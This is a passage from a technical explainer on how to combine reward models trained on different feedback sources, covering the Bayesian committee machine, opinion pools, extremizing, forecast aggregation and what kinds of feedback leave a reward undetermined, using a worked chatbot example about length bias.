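The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with BLOOMZ as the base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with LLaMA. A third model, Alpaca, wrote answers about 15% shorter after training with the new reward model than with an ordinary one, and won 57% of comparisons by human judges, counting a tie as half a win. The main expert predicted about 67.5% of held-out comparisons correctly, barely more than an ordinary reward model's 66.9%. The bias expert alone reached nearly 67%, so either length explains most of what these models can predict, or the bias expert had learned a good deal besides length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a variant that trains the two models in turn, switching every eight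 steps, and penalises any correlation between the reward and the part of it that length predicts.

Joint training still needs data that can separate the experts' contributions. Source A's comparisons show only that the weights for information and length sum to 2. An information expert with weight 0 and a length expert with weight 2 would fit A's data perfectly, although the true weights are 3 and −1. Only B's comparisons, in which length does not vary, can determine how the total divides between the two weights.

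### The Bayesian committee machine

Volker Tresp proposed the Bayesian committee machine in 2000 to combine separately trained models. It is mostly used with Gaussian processes, which are prior distributions over functions under which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. The running example is a simple case, since normal priors on the two weights make the scores of any set of replies jointly normal. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so splitting a large dataset among several models saves a great deal of time. *Distributed Gaussian Processes* (Deisenroth and Ng, 2015) puts the practical limit for a single model at around ten thousand observations.

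The product identity for posteriors applies to a model's parameters. Tresp's method applies the same rule to the model's values at a few query points, which are the items someone wants scores for. Write f for the list of true scores at those items, and D₁ and D₂ for two sets of data. Bayes' rule gives

p(f | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(f) × p(D₁ | f) × p(D₂ | D₁, f)

This is exact. The committee machine then makes one approximation, which is to drop D₁ from the last factor:

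p(D₂ | D₁, f) ≈ p(D₂ | f)

In other words, it treats the two datasets as independent once the scores at the query points are known. Bayes' rule also says that p(D₁ | f) is proportional to p(f | D₁) / p(f), and likewise for D₂. Substituting these gives

p(f | D₁, D₂) ≈ p(f | D₁) × p(f | D₂) / p(f), up to a constant

With M datasets, the same steps give the product of all M posteriors divided by M − 1 copies of the prior.

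For a single query point, let model k predict a normal distribution with mean μ_k and variance σ_k², and let the prior have mean 0 and variance σ₀². Multiplying normal distributions adds their precisions, and dividing subtracts them. The combined prediction is therefore normal, with

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_M² − (M − 1)/σ₀²

μ = σ² × (μ₁/σ₁² + … + μ_M/σ_M²)

For several query points at once, the means become vectors and the variances become covariance matrices, which also record how the scores of different items depend on each other.

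The approximation can fail because the scores at the query points may determine only part of the reward function. Suppose we know that the padded answer, with features (1, 4), has a true score of −1, so w₁ + 4w₂ = −1. Source A's data also show that w₁ + w₂ = 2, so w₁ = 3. We could then predict that people in source B choose the informative reply 95% of the time. A's data help predict B's even when we already know the score at the query point, so the two are not conditionally independent.

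### Scoring several items together

Tresp showed that the combination is exact for a model that is linear in its parameters if there are at least as many query points as free parameters and the scores at those points determine the parameters. In that case, knowing the scores is the same as knowing the whole reward function, and the datasets are independent once the reward function is known, so the approximation discards no information.

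The chatbot model has two weights, so two query points are enough. We can use the padded answer (1, 4) and the plain informative reply (1, 0). The answers (1, 4) and (2, 8) would not work, because the second answer's score is always twice the first's.

Source A's model gives the informative reply a mean of 1 and the padded answer a mean of 5. Since the weights must sum to 2, the two scores are perfectly correlated:

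score of (1, 4) = 8 − 3 × score of (1, 0)

Source B's model gives the informative reply a score of exactly 3. Combining the two gives the padded answer 8 − 9 = −1, its true score.

If we query the padded answer alone, this link disappears. A's model then gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 4.5, B's gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 16, and the prior variance is 17. The committee machine's formula gives 5.7, which is higher than either model's own score and worse than the plain average of 4. Dividing by the prior moves the combined score away from zero, on the assumption that the prior had pulled both models' scores towards zero. Here, however, the prior had raised A's score of the padded answer from −1 to 5.

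The same loss explains why combining only the marginals for each weight gave w₂ a mean of 1. That estimate has a variance of ½, so the true value of −1 is nearly three standard deviations away. The full posteriors give −1 because A's posterior includes a negative correlation between w₁ and w₂. B's data raise the estimate of w₁, and the correlation then lowers the estimate of w₂. The marginals omit the correlation, so B's data have no effect on w₂.

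For a linear model with a billion weights, Tresp's condition would require a billion query points and a covariance matrix as large as the one for the weights. Most applications therefore combine predictions one item at a time. This can work well when every source covers the same range of inputs. Tolasa, Gemalmaz and Patoglu (2025), in *Active Learning of Fractional-Order Viscoelastic Model Parameters for Realistic Haptic Rendering*, used this approach to make a touch simulator feel like real soft material. Each of 24 people tried 25 settings of the simulator and rated how close each one felt to the real material. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process to each person's ratings and combined the 24 models.

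The setting with the highest combined score was close to the values measured on the material itself. Errors on the simulator's four parameters were between 0.4% and 6.2% of the range searched. Averaging each person's best setting gave errors of 8% to 14%. In a test with 20 new people, the fitted statistical model implies that they called the best setting "close" about 92% of the time, compared with 7.5% for two settings with lower predicted scores.

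Each of the 24 people explored the same three adjustable parameters, so no model had a blind spot like A's. Tolasa and colleagues compared the committee machine with averaged settings but not with a joint model. They describe a joint Gaussian process as better at capturing general patterns but too slow to be practical. But with only 600 ratings in total, a joint fit should have been easily feasible.

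### Giving less weight to uncertain models

Deisenroth and Ng compared several ways of combining the predictions of Gaussian processes for each item. A plain product of the predictions is overconfident, because the precisions add up even where no model has any data. The Bayesian committee machine corrects for this by subtracting the extra copies of the prior's precision, but its mean can be inaccurate when many of the models have little data.

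The generalised product of experts, which Cao and Fleet proposed in 2014, raises each prediction to a power β_k. Deisenroth and Ng set every power to 1/M. The prediction then returns to the prior far from the data, but it is too uncertain near the data. Their own robust Bayesian committee machine keeps the division by the prior and lets the powers vary from item to item:

β_k = ½ × (log σ₀² − log σ_k²)

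Model k's power measures how much its data have reduced the uncertainty about the item. If the data have not reduced it at all, the power is zero and the model has no influence.

Deisenroth and Ng tested the rules by predicting how late US flights in 2008 would arrive. With 700,000 flights divided at random among 4,096 models, the robust committee machine had a typical (root mean squared) error of 27.1 minutes, compared with 28.7 for both the plain and generalised products and 33.5 for the original committee machine. With five million flights, the gap between the robust and original machines widened, with errors of 35.5 and 55.3 minutes. The method is still used, for example to combine Gaussian processes for rainfall in *Refined climatologies of future precipitation over High Mountain Asia* (2025).

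The models in these applications are only partly separate, because they share one set of hyperparameters, such as how quickly the function can vary, which the researchers fit to all the data together. Reward models from different developers usually have no hyperparameters fitted jointly in this way.

None of these rules rescues the padded answer:

| Way of combining A and B | Score of (1, 4) | Standard deviation |
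|---|---|---|
| Product | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Generalised product, powers of ½ | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Committee machine, one item | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Robust committee machine, one item | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Committee machine, two items together | −1 | 0 |

The robust version gives A's model a power of 0.66 and B's 0.03, because B's data alone reduce the variance of the padded answer's score only from 17 to 16. Combined with A's data, they determine the score completely, but a weight based on each model's own uncertainty cannot reflect that.

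### Why more data may not help

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2018) proved in *Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression* that, for several of these rules, such errors do not fade as the data grow. They considered the case where the number of observations and the number of models both grow without limit, and each model's share of the data grows too. The task is to predict a new, noisy observation, so the correct variance shrinks to the variance of the noise. A rule is consistent if its prediction approaches the correct mean and variance.

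When each model is trained on its own region of the data, the variances of the product and of both committee machines shrink to zero, even where predictions should stay uncertain. The generalised product with equal powers gives too high a variance, because most of its models were trained on data far from any given query point and make vague predictions there.

When the data are divided at random, the generalised product is consistent, and the plain product gets the mean right but not the variance. Both committee machines get even the mean wrong. Suppose every model has learned the correct mean μ, the noise variance is 1 and the prior variance of an observation is 4. As the number of models grows, the combined mean approaches μ / (1 − ¼), which is a third too large. This happens because the formula still corrects for the prior even though each model already has enough data to overcome it.

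*Some properties of nested Kriging predictors* (Bachoc, Durrande and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result for Gaussian processes, which geostatisticians call Kriging, showing that rules that weight models using only their variances can be inconsistent. Improving the formula for the weights is therefore not enough by itself to guarantee consistency.

### Sharing some of the data

Liu and colleagues address this problem by giving every model some data in common. They train one model only on a random subset of the whole dataset, and each of the others on that subset plus its own part of the data. They then multiply the other models' predictions and divide out the extra copies of the shared model's prediction, whereas the ordinary committee machine divides out copies of the prior. Each model's weight depends on how much its own part of the data reduces the uncertainty left by the shared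 subset.

This method requires the separate parts to be independent only given the shared data, which is easier to satisfy. Liu and colleagues proved that the method is consistent however the rest of the data are divided. They tested it on 450,000 songs split among 720 models and on 1.8 million electricity records split among 2,880.

| Method | Songs: error | Songs: log loss | Electricity: error | Electricity: log loss |
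|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.853 | 328.8 | 0.163 | 1040.3 |
| Generalised product | 0.853 | 0.12 | 0.163 | 24.9 |
| Committee machine | 2.692 | 156.6 | 0.0073 | 51.1 |
| Robust committee machine | 1.338 | 24.9 | 0.0027 | 85.7 |
| Shared subset | 0.732 | −0.16 | 0.0024 | −1.32 |
| One approximate joint model | 0.791 | −0.19 | 0.0042 | −1.14 |

The error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so always guessing the average would score about 1. The log loss also penalises misplaced confidence, and it is negative when a model beats a simple guess based on the average and spread of the training data. On the songs, both ordinary committee machines did worse than guessing the average. Liu and colleagues attribute the original version's failure to clustering in the data, which left some regions with few songs and weak models. Only the shared-subset method and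 the joint model achieved a negative log loss, and they did so on both datasets.

In the chatbot example, a large enough random subset would correct every model's score for the padded answer, just as shuffling the comparisons from A and B would. But this requires the sources to share raw data, which makes it a partial form of pooling.

Another remedy leaves the training alone and works out how the models' predictions depend on each other. *Nested Kriging predictions for datasets with large number of observations* (2016) treats each model's prediction as a random quantity, calculates the covariances between them from the prior and the items in each dataset, and finds the best linear combination. The result is consistent. For the padded answer, the calculation gives A's score a weight of 1.6 and B's a weight of −3:

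1.6 × 5 − 3 × 3 = −1

One score from each source is enough to recover the truth here. B's weight is negative because B's score for this answer is its estimate of w₁, and A's data imply that a higher w₁ means a lower w₂. An ordinary weighted average could not do this because its weights are positive. But finding the right weights requires knowing which items each source compared.

The calculation is also slow. On a dataset of robot arm movements split among just 16 models, Liu and colleagues found that the nested method took 2,852 seconds and theirs took 78, with similar accuracy. *Gaussian Graphical Models as an Ensemble Method for Distributed Gaussian Processes* (Jalali and Kasneci, 2022) estimates the dependence between models from their predictions instead. On a simulated function of one variable, this method was much faster than the nested method and slightly more accurate, and both beat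 the rules that assume independence. *Aggregation Models with Optimal Weights for Distributed Gaussian Processes* (2024) chooses its weights with a technique from the theory of sparse grids.

Estimating dependence from predictions alone would probably not help with the chatbot. Both models score more informative replies higher, so their scores tend to rise together, which gives no reason to choose a weight of −3.

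### Reward models that output one score

The committee machine's formulas need a variance and an explicit prior, but a typical neural reward model outputs only a single number for each reply. If we assume that every model has the same variance for every reply, the combined mean becomes a constant multiple of the average score, so it ranks replies exactly as score averaging does.

Training several copies of each source's model from different random starting points would give a rough variance for each item, which is enough for the robust committee machine. But as the padded answer shows, variances for single items can leave out crucial information. The developer could learn more by comparing the copies' scores across items. For example, copies trained on source A might have weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and comparing them would show that the padded answer's score falls as the informative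 reply's score rises. This works only if the copies differ in the directions that the data leave open. If they all settle near (1, 1), their scores will agree and seem more certain than they are.

The scores may also be on different scales. Hinton faced a version of this problem when he trained a separate product of experts on images of each digit from 0 to 9. Each product could score an image only up to an unknown constant, so he could not just choose the digit with the highest score. He trained a small additional model on labelled images to convert the ten scores into probabilities, and the combined system misclassified 1.1% of test images. Reward models trained on comparisons also have an unknown constant, but it cancels when they score replies to the same prompt. Differences in spread do not cancel, so a model whose scores vary twice as widely as another's has twice the influence on the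 average, whether or not its data are better.

A small set of new comparisons could put the scores on a common scale. If it included replies like the padded answer, it could also show that B's score needs a negative weight. But the weights 1.6 and −3 are right only for that answer. For the reply (1, 0), A's score is 1 and B's is 3, and the correct weights are 0 and 1. A developer with enough new comparisons to learn how the weights should vary from reply to reply could use those comparisons to train a reward model directly.

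## Combining forecasts when forecasters know different things

A developer who gets one score per reply from each reward model is in much the same position as someone who gets probabilities from several forecasters without their reasons. Statisticians have studied the forecasting problem for decades, and their results show how much can be learned from the probabilities alone and what other information would help.

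### Linear and logarithmic opinion pools

An opinion pool is a rule that turns several people's probabilities into one. The linear opinion pool takes a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + … + w_M p_M

The logarithmic opinion pool, which is a product of experts with weights, raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales:

p ∝ p₁^w₁ × … × p_M^w_M

Both pools use positive weights that sum to 1. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool averages the log odds. Suppose two equally weighted forecasters give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The linear pool gives 0.7. The forecasters' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, with a geometric mean of 3 to 1, so the logarithmic pool gives 0.75.

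Suppose both forecasters learn a new fact that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. We could pool their forecasts and then update the result, or let each forecaster update and then pool. A pool is externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference.

| Pool | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.875 | 0.857 |
| Logarithmic | 0.900 | 0.900 |

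Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool has this property, because updating multiplies every forecaster's probabilities by the same likelihood L. Pooling raises each copy of L to that forecaster's weight and multiplies the results, giving L^(w₁ + … + w_M), which equals L because the weights sum to 1.

External Bayesianity guarantees that the pool handles evidence correctly only when every forecaster has that evidence. One forecaster's private evidence enters the pool only through that forecaster's probability, so the pool raises its likelihood to the power of the forecaster's weight, w. With two equally weighted forecasters, private evidence that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only 3. No fixed weights can count both private and shared evidence correctly, because counting all private evidence in full requires a weight of 1 for each forecaster, which would count shared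 evidence twice.

### Two doctors

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) describes a patient who has had an MRI scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan and another sees only the blood test, and each gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is healthy. Someone who had seen both results should be more confident than either doctor, but how much more depends on the base rate and how much the evidence overlaps.

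Suppose half of such patients are healthy, and the two tests are independent once we know whether the patient is healthy. Each report of 0.9 then means that the doctor saw a result nine times as likely in a healthy patient as in a sick one. Together the results give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.988. If both doctors had read the same blood test, there would be only one result to count, and the probability would be 0.9. In an intermediate case, a shared test multiplies the odds by 3 and each doctor has a private test that multiplies them by 3 again, so the combined odds are 27 to 1, or a probability of about 0.964. Both opinion pools give 0.9 in all three cases.

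The base rate can even reverse the direction of the correction. With independent tests, the combined odds are the product of the doctors' odds divided by the prior odds, just as the product of two posteriors must be divided by the prior. If 95% of such patients are healthy, the prior odds of health are 19 to 1, so a doctor who reports a 0.9 probability of health has seen a mildly unfavorable test result. Two such reports combine to give a probability of 0.81, lower than either report.

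If two forecasters each report a probability of 0.9, we can't tell from those numbers how much of their evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a coin picked at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a toss of the chosen coin come up heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that it has two heads. If they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is also 2/3, but if they saw different tosses, it is 4/5.

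### Two coins

In the doctors' case, a combiner who found out the overlap could work out the right answer, but sometimes knowing the overlap is not enough. Suppose two people each see the toss of a different fair coin and forecast whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help either person predict a match, so both always report 0.5. Between them they have enough information to know the answer for certain, but their reports are the same whether or not the coins match, so no rule applied to the reports can recover it. Past outcomes don't help either, since a record of a thousand rounds would show the same two reports every time, with about 500 matches.

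Satopää and his co-authors also give a version in which the reports do vary. Suppose the chance of some event depends on both coins:

| First coin, second coin | Chance in world 1 | Chance in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Heads, tails | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tails, heads | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tails, tails | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In both worlds, the person who sees the first coin reports 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails, and the person who sees the second reports 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. Each pair of reports is as common in one world as in the other. But when the reports are 0.7 and 0.6, the correct combined forecast is 0.8 in one world and 1.0 in the other. Here we could tell the two worlds apart from a record of past outcomes, but not from the forecasts alone.

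### The partial information framework

These examples fit what Satopää and colleagues call the partial information framework. Each forecaster knows part of what could be known about the event and reports the event's probability given that part. Forecasters disagree only because they know or use different information. This is equivalent to assuming that every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time.

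The framework has two benchmarks for a combined forecast. The *oracular aggregator* is the probability of the event given everything the forecasters collectively know. The *revealed aggregator* is the probability given only their reports, calculated by someone who knows how the reports and the event depend on each other. In the two-coin case, the oracular aggregator is always 0 or 1, while the revealed aggregator is always 0.5. For doctors with independent tests, both are 0.988. A correctly specified joint model fitted to everyone's data corresponds to the oracular aggregator, and no method of combining separate outputs can be expected to do better than the revealed aggregator.

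An older approach treats forecasts as noisy measurements of the same thing, so averaging makes sense because the errors tend to cancel. Satopää cites a 1906 contest at a country fair in Plymouth, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. But unlike the two doctors, who were looking at different tests, these people were all looking at the same ox.

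### Why averages are underconfident

In 2010 Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average of calibrated probabilities that differ is uncalibrated, because it lies too close to the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the result to forecasts of any quantity.

The variance of a calibrated forecast measures how much the forecaster knows. It ranges from zero, for someone who knows nothing and always reports the base rate, to its maximum, for someone who knows everything and always reports the outcome. A pooled forecast, which uses everyone's information, would vary at least as much as that of the best-informed forecaster. An average varies less than its most variable member, because the forecasters' deviations from the base rate partly cancel, so it cannot match the pooled forecast.

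We can also work out how large the error is. When a calibrated forecast is higher by one unit, the outcome is higher by one unit on average. For M equally informed forecasters, with a correlation of λ between any two, an average that is higher by one unit goes with an outcome that is higher by

M / (1 + (M − 1)λ)

units, going by the best straight-line fit. With two independent forecasters this is 2, so the average moves only half as far from the base rate as it should. With λ = ½ it is 4/3, and with identical forecasts it is 1.

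Satopää splits the information into pieces to show where the loss occurs. Suppose two experts each know one private piece and one shared piece, all independent and equally important. Each expert's forecast, measured from the base rate, is the sum of the two pieces that expert knows. The table shows the weight each combined forecast gives to each piece and the squared error it adds, in units of one piece's variance.

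| Combined forecast | First private piece | Second private piece | Shared piece | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all the information | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the forecasts | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best from the forecasts alone | ⅔ | ⅔ | 4/3 | 0.33 |

The table shows that the average counts shared information correctly but gives too little weight to private information, although some writers have blamed it for counting shared information too often. The best rule overcounts the shared piece because that is the only way to give the private pieces more weight. It multiplies each forecast by ⅔, the same power that Koliander and colleagues' formula gives when sources have as many shared observations as private ones.

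Other kinds of average have the same problem. Satopää proves that a rule cannot make full use of calibrated forecasts if its result always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree. Such rules include medians, trimmed means and the logarithmic pool. The proof assumes that each forecaster's information is finite, which is true of any real person or computer.

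### Extremizing

The usual remedy is to move the average further from the base rate, which forecasters call extremizing. Satopää and Ungar use the formula

new forecast = base rate + α × (average − base rate)

with α greater than 1. Many earlier methods moved the average towards 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, but this is right only if the base rate is 0.5. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the combined forecast should go up. With α = 2 it would be 0.40.

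The right α depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues model information as many small, independent pieces that count for or against the event. Each forecaster sees the total of some of these pieces. If everyone sees the same pieces, the average needs no correction. If nobody's pieces overlap, the combiner should add up the evidence, which can lead to a very confident forecast. When the overlap is partial, moving the average slightly outwards is more likely to help than to hurt, though it can still hurt in a particular case.

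With further assumptions, such as that all forecasters are equally well informed, this model can estimate from the forecasts how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Better-informed people tend to give forecasts further from the base rate, and people who share much of their information tend to give similar forecasts. These tendencies don't always hold, so the estimate can be wrong. If two doctors both report exactly 0.9, the most likely explanation under the model is that they saw the same evidence, so the model would return 0.9 even if one had read a scan and the other a blood test.

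### Simulated and real forecasts

Satopää and Ungar compared several rules on simulated data. Five forecasters each had between 12% and 20% of the information that would determine an outcome. In one version their information did not overlap, so together they had 80% of it. In the other, every pair shared 12%, so the least informed forecaster knew nothing that the others didn't, and the group had 32%. Satopää and Ungar fitted the adjustable rules to 10,000 cases with known outcomes and tested every rule on another 10,000. Always guessing the base rate would give a mean squared error of about 1.

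| Rule | Error, no overlap | Error, high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best individual | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| Median | 0.732 | 0.849 |
| Equal average | 0.719 | 0.825 |
| Best weighted average | 0.702 | 0.789 |
| Extremized weighted average | 0.197 | 0.776 |
| Best from the forecasts alone | 0.197 | 0.684 |

When the forecasters' information did not overlap, extremizing removed more than 70% of the error. The fitted α was 5.01 with nearly equal weights, so the rule nearly summed the five forecasts, which is the right way to combine independent information. With high overlap, the equal average did worse than the best individual, and extremizing helped only a little. The best rule there adds the forecasts of the four better-informed people and subtracts three times the forecast of the fifth. Each of the four forecasts includes the shared information, and the fifth contains only that information, so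 subtracting it three times leaves one copy. Extremizing cannot do this because its weights are never negative.

They also used measurements of 1,030 concrete samples to compare combined forecasts with a joint model. One regression predicted strength from four of the ingredients, and another predicted it from the other three ingredients and the concrete's age. The joint model was a regression that used all eight variables.

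| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| First regression alone | 187.8 |
| Second regression alone | 185.7 |
| Equal average of the two | 155.7 |
| Extremized average | 133.2 |
| One regression with all eight variables | 110.9 |

Extremizing closed about half the gap between the average and the joint regression. A joint regression can adjust the weight on each ingredient to account for the others, whereas a combiner can only scale each prediction as a whole. When the two separate regressions shared two variables, extremizing helped less, reducing the error from 177.5 to 169.9. The joint regression had an easy task here, with few variables and plenty of data. A later section covers cases where joint models do worse.

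For human forecasters, most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to predict world events for a US intelligence research agency. Satopää and colleagues tested rules for combining the forecasts of 44 of its most accurate forecasters on 123 events. They scored each rule by its mean squared error (the Brier score). Always giving the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.152. The average probability scored 0.132, the average log odds 0.128, and their model, which estimated the overlap separately for each event, 0.123. This is a modest gain on a small set of events, but the model used no past outcomes.

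Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, found larger gains with a more flexible model that uses forecasts on many events to estimate how much information each person has and how much each pair shares. They compared it with the average log odds, the strongest of the simple averages, for the project's 100 most active forecasters. The model's root mean squared error was about 2% lower for forecasts made 90 to 120 days before a question was due to close, 17% lower at 60 to 90 days, and 21% lower at 30 to 60 days. One explanation they offer for the small gain at long range is that forecasters had little private information so early. The simple averages stopped improving at about 30 forecasters, while the model was still improving at 65, the largest number they tried.

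The main weakness of these models is that they attribute all disagreement to differences in information. Forecasters also make mistakes, and a rule that amplifies differences will amplify those too. Satopää acknowledges this and suggests a compromise that is closer to an average when error causes more of the variation.

### What more a combiner could know

In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) consider a combiner who knows how common each type of case is and what each forecaster reports for each type, but not the true probabilities. The combined forecast must be calibrated whatever those probabilities are. One of their examples, adapted here to two doctors, has three equally common types of patient.

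| Patient type | First doctor | Second doctor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The second doctor reports 0.1 only for type 1, so calibration means the true probability for type 1 is 0.1. The first doctor reports 0.3 for types 1 and 2, so their probabilities must average 0.3, which makes type 2's probability 0.5. The first doctor reports 0.7 only for type 3, so type 3's probability is 0.7. The combiner has recovered all three probabilities without seeing any outcomes. Averaging the two doctors' reports for each type would instead give 0.2, 0.45 and 0.65.

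In general, each possible report gives one linear equation in the unknown probabilities, and the combiner can recover whatever follows from the equations. For the matching coins, both people's reports give the same equation, that the probabilities for the four pairs of results average 0.5, so even this combiner recovers only the base rate. In the version with two worlds, the equations allow any probability between 0.6 and 1 for two heads.

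Tang and Zhang also studied how hard it is to compute the combined forecast. If the combiner may choose at random between several reports for the same type of case, an efficient algorithm can find a forecast that no other permitted forecast improves on. If the combiner must always report the same number for the same type of case, the problem is NP-hard, even with only two forecasters, one of whom always reports the base rate. This means no known efficient method solves every instance of the problem.

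Some researchers also ask forecasters what they expect others to report. This would help with the two doctors. Suppose each test is right 90% of the time. A doctor who knows that a colleague read the same test expects the colleague to report 0.9. If the colleague read an independent test, the expected report is only about 0.76, because the second test might give the opposite result. The answers would therefore show whether the doctors read the same test. With the matching coins, each person expects the other to report 0.5 in any case, so the question adds no information.

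Averaging forecasts can also lose accuracy when the forecasters have talked to each other first. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) models experts who start with equally precise, noisy estimates. Each expert averages their own estimate with those of their contacts, and a decision-maker then averages the results. If everyone has the same number of contacts, nothing is lost, because each original estimate still has equal weight. Among sparse networks, the loss is greatest when everyone talks to one central person and nobody else. With ten experts, the central person's original estimate then gets 46% of the final weight and the others get 6% each. If the original errors were independent, the final average is only about as accurate as an equal average of four of the original estimates. Reward models could have a similar problem if several developers trained them partly on labels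 from the same existing model.

### Reward models as forecasters

Like these forecasters, each reward model has learned from different data and outputs a single number. That number combines information the models share with information found only in that model's data, so averaging the scores also gives too little weight to what only one model has learned.

However, a score is not the probability of an event that anyone can check. It may rain or not rain tomorrow, but nothing will happen to show that a reply was worth 5. The closest substitute is a person's choice between two replies, since the Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in scores into a probability. A developer can then check calibration on new comparisons, but the result applies only to replies like the ones in the check. In the running example, each model is perfectly calibrated on its own source's pairs. Here are their predictions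 for how often people would prefer the padded answer to the bare reply:

| Prediction | Share preferring the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Source A's model | 99.3% |
| Source B's model | 95.3% |
| Average of the scores | 98.2% |
| Sum of the scores, as for independent evidence | 99.97% |
| Truth | 27% |

Extremizing makes the error worse because both models are wrong in the same direction. Tang and Zhang's method would not be reliable here either. A developer can run both models on any reply to get their outputs, but the method's equations also require both models to be calibrated over the same population of cases.

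Extremizing also matters less for ranking replies than for forecasting. A doctor might act differently at 0.988 than at 0.9, but multiplying every score by the same α never changes which of two replies scores higher. In training, it mainly strengthens the reward relative to other terms, such as a penalty for changing the language model too much. Overlap affects the ranking only if it differs between replies. Suppose two models both score one reply at 2 on independent evidence, and both score another at 3 on evidence they share. If we treat the scores as log odds with an even prior, the combined scores are 4 and 3, so the first reply is better even though the second has the higher average.

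The framework also assumes that everyone is forecasting the same event. But doctors and patients may want different things from a chatbot, in which case extremizing the average of their reward models would treat a difference in values as a difference in knowledge.

The padded answer fits the framework if we treat the true weights as a random draw from the modeller's prior. The two scores are then calibrated forecasts of the true score, meaning they are right on average over the weights the prior allows. The revealed aggregator is 1.6 times A's score minus 3 times B's, the same rule as in the nested Kriging calculation, and it gives the true score of −1. An extremized average cannot use negative weights, so the best it can do is give B no weight and return A's score of 5. The weight of −3 depends on what each source's data leave undetermined, so estimating how much information each model has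 would not produce it.

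## What each kind of feedback leaves undetermined about a reward

Source A's comparisons could not determine the separate weights for information and length because the two always rose together. More varied replies would have solved that. Other gaps remain no matter how much feedback of the same kind a developer collects, because several reward functions predict exactly the same feedback. Training a separate model on each source yields one of these functions, often for reasons unrelated to what people want, and averaging the models' scores carries those accidental choices into the result.

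### Shifts, scale and shaping

The unknown constant in a comparison model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt. It doesn't affect how an average ranks replies to the same prompt, but *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that it makes the minimum or median of several models' scores meaningless. Suppose one model scores two replies at 0 and 1, and another scores them at 11 and 10. The models rank the replies in opposite orders, and the averages tie. The minimums are 0 and 1, so the ranking comes entirely from the model with the lower constant. To fix this, the paper adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps scores centred near zero.

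The scale of the reward is harder to determine. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference in rewards multiplied by the consistency parameter β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying every reward by a number c and dividing every β by c therefore changes no prediction. If people choose one reply over another 88% of the time, its reward could be higher by 2 with β = 1, or by 1 with β = 2.

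Potential-based shaping applies to behaviour that unfolds in steps. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. For example, suppose a robot can be in a hall or a kitchen, with γ = 0.9. People want it in the kitchen, so each minute it stays there earns a reward of 1. We then assign the hall a potential of 0 and the kitchen a potential of 10.

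| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Go from hall to kitchen | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Go from kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 |

The original reward function rewards the robot for being in the kitchen, while the shaped one rewards it for arriving and penalizes it for leaving. But a robot that starts in the hall, goes to the kitchen and stays there collects a discounted total of 9 under either function. The potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so over a whole episode shaping only subtracts the potential of the starting state from the total. That amount is the same for every plan from the same start, so the best plan stays the best. The constant for each prompt is a special case, in which the prompt is the starting state and the episode ends after one reply.

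### What each source can detect

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward leave each kind of feedback unchanged. The results assume unlimited data from a fixed environment, people who behave exactly as the model says and, for noisy feedback, a known β. An episode here runs from a permitted starting state to the end, and a fragment is any stretch of behaviour.

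| Feedback | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward (return) of each episode | Shaping with a potential of zero at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
| Error-free comparisons of episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every start, changes of scale, and possibly more |
| Noisy demonstrations | Any shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
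| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the demonstrator goes |

In addition, none of these sources provides evidence about steps that can never happen.

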